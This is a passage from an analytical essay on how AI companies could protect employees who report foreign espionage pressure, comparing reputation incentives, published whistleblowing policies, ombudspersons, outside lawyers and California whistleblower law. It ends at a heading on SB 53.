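The formula assumes that trust never returns once lost. This favors the theory, because people forget, new staff haven't heard the story, and a new head of security can promise to do better. If trust returns after two years, the company with a V of $2 million loses only $3.4 million, and it should break its promise even if everyone finds out.

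### Secrecy and short horizons

The reputation argument works best for promises that a company visibly keeps or breaks, like annual bonuses. Breaches are harder to see in security cases. For a breach to damage the company's reputation, colleagues have to notice that the engineer has left or lost his access, find out that he had reported foreign pressure, and conclude that the company punished him for it. If the chances of these are 60%, 10% and 50%, each given the one before, q is 3%. With V at $2 million, the expected cost of breaking the promise is only $540,000, far less than the $4 million it saves. With V at $20 million, the expected cost is $5.4 million, which exceeds the saving by a small margin, so the company keeps its promise.

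Colleagues also have to agree on what they saw. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. The dismissals are public knowledge, but people still disagree about whether OpenAI broke a promise.

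A company cannot simply give up secrecy to make its promise more believable, because the engineer's family may suffer if the caller learns of his report. But while confidentiality makes it safe for him to speak, it also means the company risks less damage to its reputation if it mistreats him.

Publishing totals would ease this conflict. Without naming anyone, a company could disclose that 14 employees reported foreign pressure over three years and that 13 still work there with the same access. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports AI staff with concerns about their employers, wants companies to publish figures like these for whistleblowing in general, including the share of employees who leave after reporting. AIWI's open call for greater transparency, *AI Companies*, cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing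 cases. But if only two people reported pressure last year, colleagues might guess who they were, and the foreign state could read the figures too.

A short horizon weakens the promise by lowering d, which depends on how long the company's reputation is likely to matter as well as on the interest rate. If interest is 5% and the company has a 5% chance each year of losing the value of its reputation by failing or changing hands, d is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.9. If that chance rises to 35%, d falls to about 0.62, and the reputation is worth only 1.6 years of V instead of nine. With V at $2 million, that is about $3.3 million, so the company gains by breaking its promise even if discovery is certain.

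A company might place little value on a reputation whose benefits arrive over a decade if it is short of cash, or if its leaders believe that the race to build advanced AI will be decided within two years.

The head of security may have an even shorter horizon, because she might take another job next year. Kreps answers that the firm outlives her and its owners will want to protect its name. That works only if somebody above her can see how she treats staff who report pressure and holds her accountable for it. A buyer can inspect a company's accounts, but would have trouble valuing its engineers' belief that they can safely talk to the security team.

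### What OpenAI's policy covers

A published policy can raise q because staff and outsiders can compare its text with what the company did, but only if the text covers the case. OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, before any other leading AI company. The current *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 12 January, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

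OpenAI's policy defines retaliation broadly, as any adverse action against someone for using their rights under the policy, or any action meant to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. Its examples include demotion, reduced responsibilities, a pattern of isolating someone, and attempted dismissal. An engineer who loses interesting work after making a protected report can therefore point to clear language in the policy.

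A report of foreign pressure is much less clearly protected. OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI safety concern needs more attention. The engineer must fit his report into one of those categories, even though no colleague has done anything wrong.

The policy defines misconduct as conduct that violates the law, a regulation or OpenAI policy, or that creates a health and safety risk at work. The caller's conduct fits that definition, since threatening a man's family to obtain trade secrets is a crime. But the policy's description of what staff should report refers to misconduct by OpenAI personnel or by third parties the company works with, such as suppliers and partners, and a foreign agent is neither. The examples under "Security" are also things insiders do, such as bypassing access controls or taking internal data out of the company.

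The other category, AI safety concerns, doesn't fit well either. It covers concerns that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, and the examples include potential for misuse. The engineer could rightly argue that a stolen model would be dangerous in the hands of a foreign government, but he is reporting an attempt to steal the technology, not a fault in it.

Other passages help the engineer. OpenAI encourages staff to speak up about something that feels off and might break the law or create a serious safety risk to the company. It also asks people who are unsure whether something counts as misconduct to report it anyway, and it lists its Global Security Investigations team among the places to go. A reasonable person at OpenAI would probably treat the engineer's report as protected. But that depends on the company reading its policy generously, and he needs to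 know whether he is protected before he speaks.

An employee like the Google engineer whom a stranger approached at a gym would have a harder case, because inviting someone to lunch is not illegal. He would have to argue that he reasonably suspected attempted espionage, perhaps based only on a feeling that the stranger's story was wrong. Security teams want to hear about such approaches before the evidence gets any stronger.

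OpenAI's policy forbids adverse action taken because someone raised a concern. Even if that covers the engineer's report, it may not cover action taken because of the pressure he reported. The head of security could sincerely say that she moved him off the newest model because of the threat, and would have done so however she had learned about his brother. A no-fault promise has to rule out both reasons for acting against him, and OpenAI's text clearly rules out only retaliation for the report.

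The definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion is sensible, because otherwise an employee could avoid a bad review by filing a report the week before. But a manager who distrusts the engineer can give him a poor rating, then a list of targets, then a smaller bonus, and call each step performance management. The word "honest" offers some protection, although it may apply only to feedback. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey of AI insiders expected official reporting to lead to subtle consequences like these rather than dismissal.

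An employee who reports late has a further problem, because OpenAI lists undisclosed activities and relationships as misconduct, under conflicts of interest. Suppose the engineer had met a friendly consultant three times before realising that the man worked for a foreign government. The engineer's report would then reveal a relationship that he perhaps should have disclosed earlier. The policy doesn't promise leniency to people who report themselves, yet the company most needs to hear from someone whom an agent has been cultivating for months.

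OpenAI's procedures are better than its definitions. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30. Staff can report and exchange messages with investigators anonymously through its Integrity Line, though an engineer who describes a threat to his brother would often reveal who he is. For certain kinds of complaint, including retaliation, the company may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes. That is early to look for punishment, since a manager who wants to get rid of the engineer may wait for the next review or reorganisation.

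AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment from 27 January, called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. By AIWI's count, OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found no binding language to make the ban on retaliation enforceable beyond what the law already requires, no right of appeal, and no published measures of how well the system works. The argument from reputation doesn't depend on courts, so the lack of binding language doesn't defeat it. The lack of published measures is a bigger problem for it, because without them staff have little to judge the company by.

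### What the other companies publish

The most recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which uses evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute's staff rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and the company's survey answers, and gave zero where they had no information. The table compares these ratings with those from the previous edition, in winter 2025.

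| Company | What the public could read by 3 June 2026 | Score, winter 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | A general reporting policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which has a no-retaliation clause | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy, but not its whistleblower policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
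| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI without publishing a full policy, because the institute gave it credit for what it disclosed in the survey. Google's staff may know the rules well, which is enough in Bull's model, but an applicant choosing between the two companies cannot read the full policy.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures Anthropic intends to take as its models become more capable. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under policies that it had not published as of 18 December. An employee might use the published policy to report that the company protects its model weights badly, but the policy doesn't cover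 a phone call from a foreign agent, because the call is not a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy by anyone at Anthropic.

Small differences in the scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI ten for anonymous two-way communication in the winter but zero in July, although OpenAI's policy expressly provides for it. Meta's rise probably reflects better disclosure as much as better protection, since it had not answered the earlier survey. But in both editions, all five companies scored zero for monitoring reporters for at least 12 months after an investigation and for measuring how well their systems work. Anthropic has publicly committed to monitoring and reviewing compliance with its policy, and the results would be evidence its staff could use.

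Neither group's comparison covers how a company treats people whom a foreign state has approached. The 29 points come mostly from whistleblowing standards, which cover employees who report wrongdoing by their own organisation. A company could score ten out of ten and still have promised nothing to the engineer. It may also have a good internal rule about suspicious contacts that neither group has seen.

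Public comparison seems to influence companies. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that the industry had begun to take his institute's index more seriously, and gave Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example, though he is not a neutral judge of the index. Anthropic published its policy five months after AIWI began campaigning for companies to do so, but a California law requiring internal reporting channels was about to take effect, and that may have mattered more. AIWI reported that one unnamed AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, so concern for reputation can also lead a company to try to silence its critics.

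### How AI companies have treated earlier promises

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

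OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and released most of them from the agreements. The Information has since confirmed that the policy is gone. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses except where a current or former employee has made a mutual agreement with the company.

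The episode fits the reputation model closely. While the agreements stayed secret, q was near zero and the company kept a term that outraged its own staff once they learned of it. When q rose to one, the company reversed course within days, without a court order. The reversal has lasted for more than two years, which suggests that it was more than a temporary gesture.

An engineer punished for reporting foreign pressure would find it much harder to hurt the company's reputation by going public. The equity terms affected everyone who left, were in writing, and were easy for newspaper readers to understand. His case would affect one person, the evidence would mostly be in the security team's files, and the company could give a respectable reason for what it did. Somebody also had to risk a fortune to bring the equity terms to light, while the engineer might have to risk his brother's safety.

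Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitments is a harder case for the reputation view because the retreat was public. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, on the reasoning that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

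The change was public. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of moving goalposts and urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Yet the company's overall grade stayed at C+, the highest of the nine companies in the index.

The penalty was small partly because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pause pledges, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported from the index. A researcher who wanted to punish Anthropic by joining a more reliable competitor had few options. V is the advantage of being trusted more than the alternatives, and it shrinks when all the alternatives break their word too. If every leading AI company quietly removed staff who reported foreign pressure, each would lose little by doing so.

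It would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic would also abandon an engineer, because pausing could have lost the company billions of dollars and its place among the leading developers, while keeping him costs $4 million in the example. A reputation too small to back a promise to pause can still be more than enough to back a promise to keep him. Anthropic also changed its policy openly, with a new version number, whereas a company that punishes an employee for reporting breaks its word to someone who has already relied on it.

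The change does show how little a prominent published commitment restrains a company once its leaders decide that circumstances are different. They can revise the text and give reasons that many people will accept. An employee therefore has more reason to worry about an emailed revision to a no-fault policy, reserving the company's right to take "appropriate security measures" after a report, than about a flagrant breach of the policy.

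Publicity can also change a company without helping the person who was hurt. AIWI reviewed six cases of publicly named AI whistleblowers and found that some change at the company followed in every case. The sample is biased because it excludes cases that stayed quiet. In one of the six, Google executives blocked a researcher's paper that her manager had approved, and she was pushed out. The case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit, which may have helped later researchers. But the engineer has to weigh what reporting would mean for him, and he gains little if the company repairs its reputation after he has gone home.

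## The case for ombudspersons and outside channels

A company can't punish an employee for a report if it doesn't know who made it. Contracts and reputation are meant to influence what the head of security does once she has the engineer's name. An independent recipient can keep the name from her, and then it matters much less whether she would be tempted to remove him or whether colleagues would find out if she did. In the reporting rule, p stays close to zero as long as the company doesn't know who he is.

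The engineer also needs advice before he needs protection. He may not know whether the caller is an intelligence officer or a scammer, whether hanging up would endanger his brother, or whether his contract requires him to report the call. If only the security team can answer these questions, he has to report the call to find out whether he should.

### How an ombudsperson works

Many universities and some large companies have an ombudsperson, whom staff can consult off the record. The International Ombuds Association, the profession's main body, publishes standards for the job. *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) shows the existing text beside proposed revisions, and both versions are based on the same four principles.

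Independence means that the ombudsperson works outside ordinary management, reports to the highest possible authority, controls the office's budget and holds no other post that would compromise the role. Impartiality means taking neither the employee's side nor the company's. Informality means that the ombudsperson makes no decisions, conducts no formal investigations and keeps no permanent records of confidential information. Confidentiality covers even the fact that someone came to the ombudsperson, who acts on a person's problem only with their permission or in a way that does not reveal who they are.

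The engineer could therefore describe the call to the ombudsperson and ask what usually happens to people who report such calls. If he agreed, the ombudsperson could warn the security team that somebody is threatening researchers' relatives, without saying whose.

But the company creates the office, appoints and pays the ombudsperson, and can close the office. The standards also let an ombudsperson break a confidence when silence could result in an imminent risk of serious harm. *An Overview of Ombuds Confidentiality* (2023), the International Ombuds Association's guide for company lawyers and ombudspersons, notes that corporations may count a risk to sensitive proprietary information as imminent, and that defence-oriented organisations may count any compromise of national security. A foreign agent's demand for an AI model's training method could involve both risks. The engineer should ask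 about this exception before he describes the call, unless the office's charter says that a threat the employee has resisted is not in itself an imminent risk.

Telling an ombudsperson is also not the same as telling the company. The association advises organisations to make clear that the office cannot receive formal notice on their behalf. This protects the engineer while he is anonymous, but if the company later dismisses him, it can say it never knew about any report.

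### *Carman* and later rulings

A promise of confidentiality does not bind a court. An ombudsperson can refuse to testify or hand over notes only if the law recognises a privilege, a right to withhold evidence like the one that covers conversations with a lawyer.

The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Frank Carman, a manager, in October 1992. He sued for age discrimination and asked for a company ombudsman's notes. The trial court let the company withhold them under an "ombudsman privilege" and later ruled for the company. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit reversed that decision in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (Arnold, 1997).

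Chief Judge Richard Arnold wrote that courts create new privileges only where the public benefit outweighs the loss of evidence. McDonnell Douglas had offered no evidence that ombudspersons settle disputes better than other methods do. An earlier court had been impressed that the company's office received about 4,800 communications in roughly six years, but nobody had explained what that number meant. Arnold also doubted that the prospect of a lawsuit keeps employees away from the ombudsman. He thought they were more likely to fear that the ombudsman favours the company and repeats everything to management, and a privilege would not ease that fear.

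He was probably right about most employees, including the engineer, who worries about the head of security before a judge. The engineer might not even want the privilege, since McDonnell Douglas was using it to keep evidence from a man it had laid off. If his employer dismissed him, an ombudsperson's dated note of what he said could be among his best evidence, but an ombudsperson who follows the standards would have destroyed it.

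The International Ombuds Association blames the result in *Carman* partly on the company, which had discontinued its ombuds programme and did not defend the privilege vigorously. But later federal courts have mostly ruled the same way. The Tenth Circuit held in 1999 that federal law recognises no such privilege. The Northern District of California considered the question in 2013, in *Gazzano v. Stanford University*. Dan Gazzano, a groundskeeper, had told Stanford's ombudsman that a man convicted of embezzlement was still advising his union. The ombudsman did not pursue the matter, so Gazzano wrote to the Labor Department. Stanford later dismissed him, and its stated reason was uncouth language. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal ordered Stanford to hand over Gazzano's communications with the ombudsman. He added that if a privilege existed, it would probably belong to the employee.

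Government ombudspersons have done better at keeping their communications confidential. In 2019, for example, a federal court in Nebraska protected a state ombudsperson's office's communications. California's courts have given some protection under the state constitution's right to privacy, but since 2017 the person claiming privacy has had to justify the claim.

The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges states to pass a model law under which nobody could compel an ombudsperson to disclose confidential information, except to prevent imminent serious harm or where another law expressly requires disclosure. The International Ombuds Association (2026) reports that in mid-2026 a joint task force was still working out how to lobby for the law. A state that passed it could not guarantee confidentiality in a federal prosecution, where federal rules decide what is privileged, and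 a case about foreign spying would normally be federal.

### Lawyers, nonprofits and the FBI

The engineer gets firmer legal protection from his own lawyer, because he controls the attorney-client privilege and can decide whether to waive it. The company's lawyers represent the company, so it controls the privilege over what he tells them and can pass his account to the government.

A lawyer can also speak for a client without naming him. In *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), the federal appeals court that covers California let a tax lawyer withhold the names of clients who had paid overdue taxes anonymously through him. Later courts have read the case narrowly, and a client's name is not usually privileged. Still, the lawyer has a professional duty not to volunteer it, and the company has no power to demand it. In 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter asking for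 a right to warn the public about AI risks. Six of them did not give their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group for free, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

The company could pay for the lawyer, since professional rules generally allow a third party to pay if the client consents and the payer does not interfere. If the company paid an outside law firm an annual fee, it would also avoid invoices that reveal when someone first asked for help.

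Nonprofits are easier to approach but offer less. AIWI directs AI staff to free legal help. Psst, another nonprofit, gives technology workers an encrypted place to deposit information and looks for others with the same concern. Both mainly serve people worried about their employer's conduct, whereas the engineer is worried about foreign pressure. But a nonprofit that hears from staff at several companies might notice that the same supposed consultant has befriended researchers at three of them, which no single company could see.

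What the engineer tells a nonprofit is privileged only if he is seeking legal advice from its lawyers. A federal trade secret statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected crime. It doesn't cover disclosures to a nonprofit caseworker who isn't a lawyer, so the engineer should leave out technical details until he has a lawyer.

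Unlike the others, the FBI can investigate the caller. It accepts anonymous tips, but agents can do little with this one unless they can reach the engineer and examine his phone. Once they know who he is, he loses much of his control over what happens next. They may ask him to keep the caller talking, consult other agencies or warn his employer. The government can often refuse to name an informer in court, but that right is the government's, not his, and a judge may override it if a defendant needs the name for a fair trial. A visa holder may also hesitate because the same government decides whether he can stay. The FBI also has no authority in the country where his brother lives.

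| Recipient | Who learns the name? | What protects the conversation? | What can the recipient do? | Whom does the recipient answer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsperson | The ombudsperson, and others with his permission or in an emergency | A promise of confidentiality, but no reliable federal privilege | Advise him and pass on a warning without his name | The company's top leadership |
| His own lawyer | The lawyer | Attorney-client privilege, which he controls | Advise him and bargain with the company | Him, the courts and the state bar |
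| Nonprofit | Its staff, if he tells them | A promise of confidentiality, plus privilege if he seeks legal advice from its lawyers | Find him a lawyer and compare reports across companies | Its board and funders |
| FBI | Agents, and possibly other agencies and his employer | The government's right to withhold an informer's name | Investigate the caller | The Attorney General, with oversight by Congress and the courts |

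Of the four, only the lawyer has a duty to take his side.

### Deliberately uncertain reports

A company's response to a report can reveal who made it, even if nobody leaks a name. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, modelled this problem as a game between an organisation, a wrongdoer and a potential whistleblower. The wrongdoer threatens to retaliate if the organisation intervenes. If the organisation responds too closely to reports, he can infer from an intervention that the whistleblower spoke, and people stop reporting.

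Their solution is to make interventions less informative about whether a worker complained. Suppose a manager harasses a worker and threatens to punish her if anyone investigates him. If the company investigates after every complaint and only then, complaining raises her chance of punishment from zero to 100%. If it investigates after half of all complaints, and 30% of the time without one, complaining raises her chance of punishment by only 20 percentage points. The manager would also have to punish workers who had kept quiet, which gives them less reason to obey him.

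The drawback is that the company ignores half the complaints and investigates some innocent managers. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), an earlier version of the theory, suggests starting with few interventions until people are willing to complain, then increasing them without making each one more revealing.

In the engineer's case, the foreign caller is in the same position as the manager and may watch for signs that the engineer has talked, such as a sudden change of team. If the company regularly moves researchers between projects and interviews everyone about security, the caller can learn little from those signs. These routines don't hide the engineer from the head of security if she already has his name.

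Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a related idea at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. In a phone survey, they asked 2,245 workers at two factories about harassment by their direct supervisors, and randomly assigned each worker to one of nine combinations of survey methods. One method, hard garbling, automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints. A worker whose complaint leaked could plausibly say the system had generated it.

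When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. Hard garbling raised reporting by 290%, 271% and 45% respectively, not counting the automatic complaints. Neither building rapport with workers before the questions nor leaving out the names of their team and supervisor had a significant effect. The last result is perhaps the most useful for reports of foreign pressure, because it suggests that giving people a way to deny what they said may reassure them more than collecting less identifying information.

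In an older method, respondents randomise their own answers by rolling a die in private and saying "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth. But frightened people can ignore the die and say "no", which makes a "yes" incriminating again. Hard garbling avoids this because respondents can't override the randomising.

An AI company could have an outside firm ask 1,000 employees whether they suspect a foreign state has approached them. The firm picks 200 people at random and records "yes" for them whatever they say. If 20 employees suspect this and say so, about four will be among the 200 and 16 among the rest, so the company sees about 216 "yes" answers. It subtracts 200, divides the remaining 16 by 0.8 (the share of staff whose answers the firm left alone) and gets an estimate of 20 employees.

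Only 20 of the 216 recorded "yes" answers (about 9%) are genuine. In the earlier example, the company gained by replacing anyone whose chance of leaking was above 0.2%. If a genuine target has a 1% chance of leaking under pressure, somebody with a recorded "yes" has about a 0.09% chance of leaking for that reason, which is too low to justify replacing them. But the company also doesn't know which 20 people need help. It could invite all 216 to talk privately with an outside lawyer, and accepting would reveal little about any of them.

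The Bangladeshi study did not test that second step. It was also about abuse by supervisors, which workers presumably want the company to stop, while the engineer might see an honest answer as a confession of weakness. But its results are evidence against relying on a nonprofit to match reports, because victims were often isolated. On teams where at least one worker had been threatened, the chance that another had been was 17%, so an engineer who waits for a second target to come forward may wait a long time.

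### When the report is about the reporter

Most whistleblowing schemes can investigate an accusation without knowing who made it. If an anonymous employee says that a manager is forging invoices, the company can check the invoices. A report of foreign pressure, though, is about the person making it. The company can't adjust an engineer's access, help with his visa or watch for further attempts to pressure him unless it knows who he is, so a channel that keeps him permanently anonymous also prevents most of the actions his report was meant to prompt.

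A careless anonymous warning can also hurt his colleagues, and so do more harm than one that names him. Suppose the company learns only that a particular foreign state is threatening the family of someone on the training team. If four people on the team have relatives there, each has on average a 0.25% chance of leaking, which is above the 0.2% at which the company gains by replacing them. The company would then save money by removing all four, though three of them never received a threat. Discrimination law may stop it from dismissing them over their origins, but the company could still quietly keep them off sensitive work.

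This objection defeats permanent anonymity but is much weaker against a few days of anonymity, because the engineer can get advice first and then negotiate the terms for giving his name.

Suppose the caller threatens the engineer's brother. That evening the engineer calls, from his own phone, a law firm that the company pays to advise staff. The lawyer tells him to save the messages and not to reply. She asks whether he has already given anything away, whether the caller set a deadline, and whether anyone can safely warn the brother. If the danger is immediate, for instance if the caller already has a working password, she advises him to tell the company and the FBI that night. Otherwise he takes a few days' holiday, which keeps him away from the model without attracting attention.

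On Wednesday the lawyer phones one designated person at the company. She says that a client with sensitive access has refused a demand from someone who appears to be acting for a foreign state. She describes that person's technique but leaves out the country and the team. She says her client will come forward if the company first signs an agreement that protects his job and salary for three years, limits who may learn his name, and sets a date for reviewing any loss of access. The company would also promise not to try to identify him if the talks fail.

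The company has a good reason to sign. It can't replace the employee while he is anonymous, so without an agreement it keeps an unknown employee who, on the earlier figures, represents an expected loss of $5 million. If the agreement lets the company move him to less sensitive work, and this cuts his chance of leaking from 1% to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $1 million. The company is then $4 million better off, minus the cost of the protection, even though it has given up the option of dismissing him.

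If the company signs, then by Friday he gives his name and meets the security team with the lawyer. They can then decide together how to approach the FBI. He has a signed contract instead of a handbook promise, but once the company has his name he depends on that contract, and there are limits on what a court would award him if the company broke it.

The company may refuse to sign. It may suspect that an employee who expects to lose his job has made up the claim, although lawyers are not allowed to knowingly lie for a client and the agreement can lapse if the story proves untrue. Its security team will also object that a pressured employee keeps his access during the talks, a problem that taking holiday only partly solves. The delay is a drawback if he would otherwise have gone straight to the company, but not if he would have told nobody. Staff with government security clearances are less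 free to negotiate first, because their clearance obliges them to report suspicious contacts promptly.

Most of the delay comes from negotiating terms while the threat is ongoing. The company could avoid that by giving the law firm a signed agreement in advance, with a blank space for the employee's name.

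## The case for statute

Private protections depend on the employer. The company drafts the contract, can withdraw the policy and pays the ombudsperson. A law firm can hold a signed agreement for an employee who later reports foreign pressure, but only if the company chooses to offer one, and the company can stop offering it the next year. Many whistleblower advocates conclude that employees can safely rely only on a duty the employer cannot rewrite, which in practice means a statute.

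The strongest argument for a statute is that it protects employees where private promises fail. A new chief executive can cancel a policy by email, as *Asmus* allows, but cannot cancel a law. A statute covers the new graduate who had no bargaining power and the engineer who signed an ordinary at-will letter. It can let a judge reinstate an employee, which courts do not normally do for breach of contract. It also binds every competitor, so a company that keeps an engineer despite foreign pressure doesn't take on a risk that its rivals avoid. A legislature can repeal a law, but it has to act in public and will rarely do so to get rid of one employee.

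Sayidali and colleagues also argue from history that Congress should protect AI staff before a catastrophe. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, in both cases after insiders had kept quiet.

The argument is persuasive when employees report their own employer, the case most whistleblower laws were written for. The engineer whose brother is under threat wants to report a foreign state, and his employer may have done nothing wrong. A law helps him only if it protects an employee who reports a foreign state's actions even if the employer broke no rule.

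### *Foley* and the employer's private interest

Daniel Foley lost his job after reporting that the FBI was investigating his new boss. The California Supreme Court let him sue for breach of an implied contract but rejected his claim that the dismissal violated public policy. In California, even an at-will employee can bring a public-policy claim if the reason for the dismissal offends a fundamental policy in the law, such as when a company fires someone for refusing to fix prices. A public-policy claim is worth more than a contract claim because a jury can award punitive damages and compensation for distress.

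The court rejected the claim because Foley had helped only his employer. In a passage quoted in *Collier v. Superior Court* (1991), the judges held that no such claim arises when a duty to inform the employer "serves only the private interest of the employer". The Los Angeles Times (1988) described the ruling similarly the next day.

This reasoning works against the engineer. When he tells the security team about the call, the most obvious beneficiary is the company whose secrets he is protecting. If the company had written a no-fault promise to encourage such reports, it could even cite the promise as evidence that the reports serve its private interest.

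*Collier* itself softened the rule. An employee of the entertainment company MCA had told his superiors about colleagues' shipments of promotional recordings that suggested kickbacks and tax evasion. The appeal court let him sue because such crimes harm the public as well as the employer. A foreign government's theft of an advanced AI model presumably does too. California's legislature has since given the engineer a better argument, so he no longer has to rely on this one.

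### Section 1102.5 and crimes by outsiders

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code is California's general whistleblower law. In Foley's day, it protected only reports to the government. Since January 2014, it has also protected reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the section covers employees in every industry but not contractors.

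This wording does not require the employer to be the lawbreaker, and two appeal courts have refused to add that requirement. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a supervisor at a waste company suspected staff at recycling centres of fraudulently inflating the weights on which the state pays refunds. The court held that the section protects reports of unlawful acts by third parties, such as contractors and other employees, as well as by the employer.

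*Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S., Inc.* (2015) went further. Rosa Cardenas, who worked at a dental practice, told the police that a colleague might have stolen her wedding ring at work. The practice dismissed her, and a jury awarded her about $118,000. The practice argued on appeal that the theft was a private matter unrelated to how it ran its business. The court upheld the award because theft is a crime and she had reported it to the police.

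If the law protects a report about a stolen ring, it should protect one about a foreign government's attempt to steal an AI model. The one difference is that the engineer would be telling only his company, while both earlier employees relied on reports to law enforcement, under the pre-2014 text. The company's lawyers could argue that the newer words about authority to "correct the violation" assume a violation inside the company, since nobody there can correct a foreign intelligence service. That argument is weak, because the security team can investigate the call even if it can't stop the caller, and because a report to the engineer's own manager doesn't depend on those words.

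The list of recipients matters more if he talks to an ombudsperson. An ombudsperson normally has no authority over him and no power to investigate or correct anything, so he should assume section 1102.5 does not cover that conversation. But the section also forbids an employer from retaliating because it believes an employee has made a protected report or may make one. This gives him some protection if the company guesses his name while his lawyer is still negotiating.

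An employee who reports a caller to the security team doesn't lose protection just because the team already knew about the caller. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a report can qualify for protection even if the recipient already has the information. The employee in that case had complained to a bar owner about unpaid wages, and the owner responded by threatening to report her to the immigration authorities.

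### Which approaches break the law

Section 1102.5 requires the engineer to have reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke a law, and the phone call easily meets this test. Under 18 U.S.C. 1831, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government is economic espionage, and the statute also punishes attempts and conspiracies. It covers conduct abroad if someone commits an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States. A defence lawyer might dispute whether a refused demand is an attempt, or whether a call from overseas is an act in the United States. But the engineer needs only reasonable cause for his belief, and threatening a man's brother to obtain secrets is plausibly also attempted extortion.

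The stranger at the gym is harder. Inviting someone to lunch is legal. But under 18 U.S.C. 951, anyone who acts in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government must first notify the Attorney General, with exceptions for diplomats and some lawful commercial dealings. Prosecutors don't have to show that the agent stole or even requested a secret. If a foreign government sent the woman to befriend the Google engineer and she had notified nobody, she was probably committing a crime before she mentioned lunch. (The better-known Foreign Agents Registration Act is less useful here, because it is mainly about lobbying, publicity and similar work.)

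The Google engineer would still have to show that his suspicion was reasonable. California courts don't require an employee to name the statute in his report, but they expect more than a feeling. It would help if he had noticed that the story about growing up near his home town was false.

Some approaches break no American law. Suppose a researcher visits her parents abroad and an official invites her to tea, praises her career and asks her to stay in touch. Section 951 covers only agents acting in the United States, and the official has neither threatened her nor asked for a secret. A foreign university might also offer her a well-paid summer lectureship, with no conditions in the first year. Companies often most want to know about approaches like these, because the employee has not yet given anything away. If she reports one and the company dismisses her for it, section 1102.5 probably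 does not protect her.

She therefore has to make a legal judgment before she speaks, and she bears the consequences if she is wrong. Legislators could remove the problem by protecting reports of any suspected foreign approach, whether or not the approach was a crime.

### Remedies under section 1102.5

An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can recover lost pay, compensation for distress and, in serious cases, punitive damages. He can also ask a judge to protect his job temporarily while the case continues. This protection may be the most valuable part of the law for a visa holder with 60 days to find a new sponsor, since damages awarded three years later would not keep him in the country.

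The statutory penalty is much weaker. It is at most $10,000 for each violation, or 0.25% of the $4 million that the company in the earlier example saves by replacing the engineer. Section 1103 also makes retaliation a misdemeanour, with up to a year in jail for an individual and a fine of up to $5,000 for a corporation. A manager who took the threat of jail seriously would hesitate, but prosecutions are rare, so most of the deterrence has to come from private lawsuits.

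The section also has the same gap as OpenAI's policy, because it forbids punishing the engineer for his report but not acting on the threat he reported. The head of security could still argue that she was responding to the threat, and whether that defence succeeded would depend on the evidence.

### SB 53

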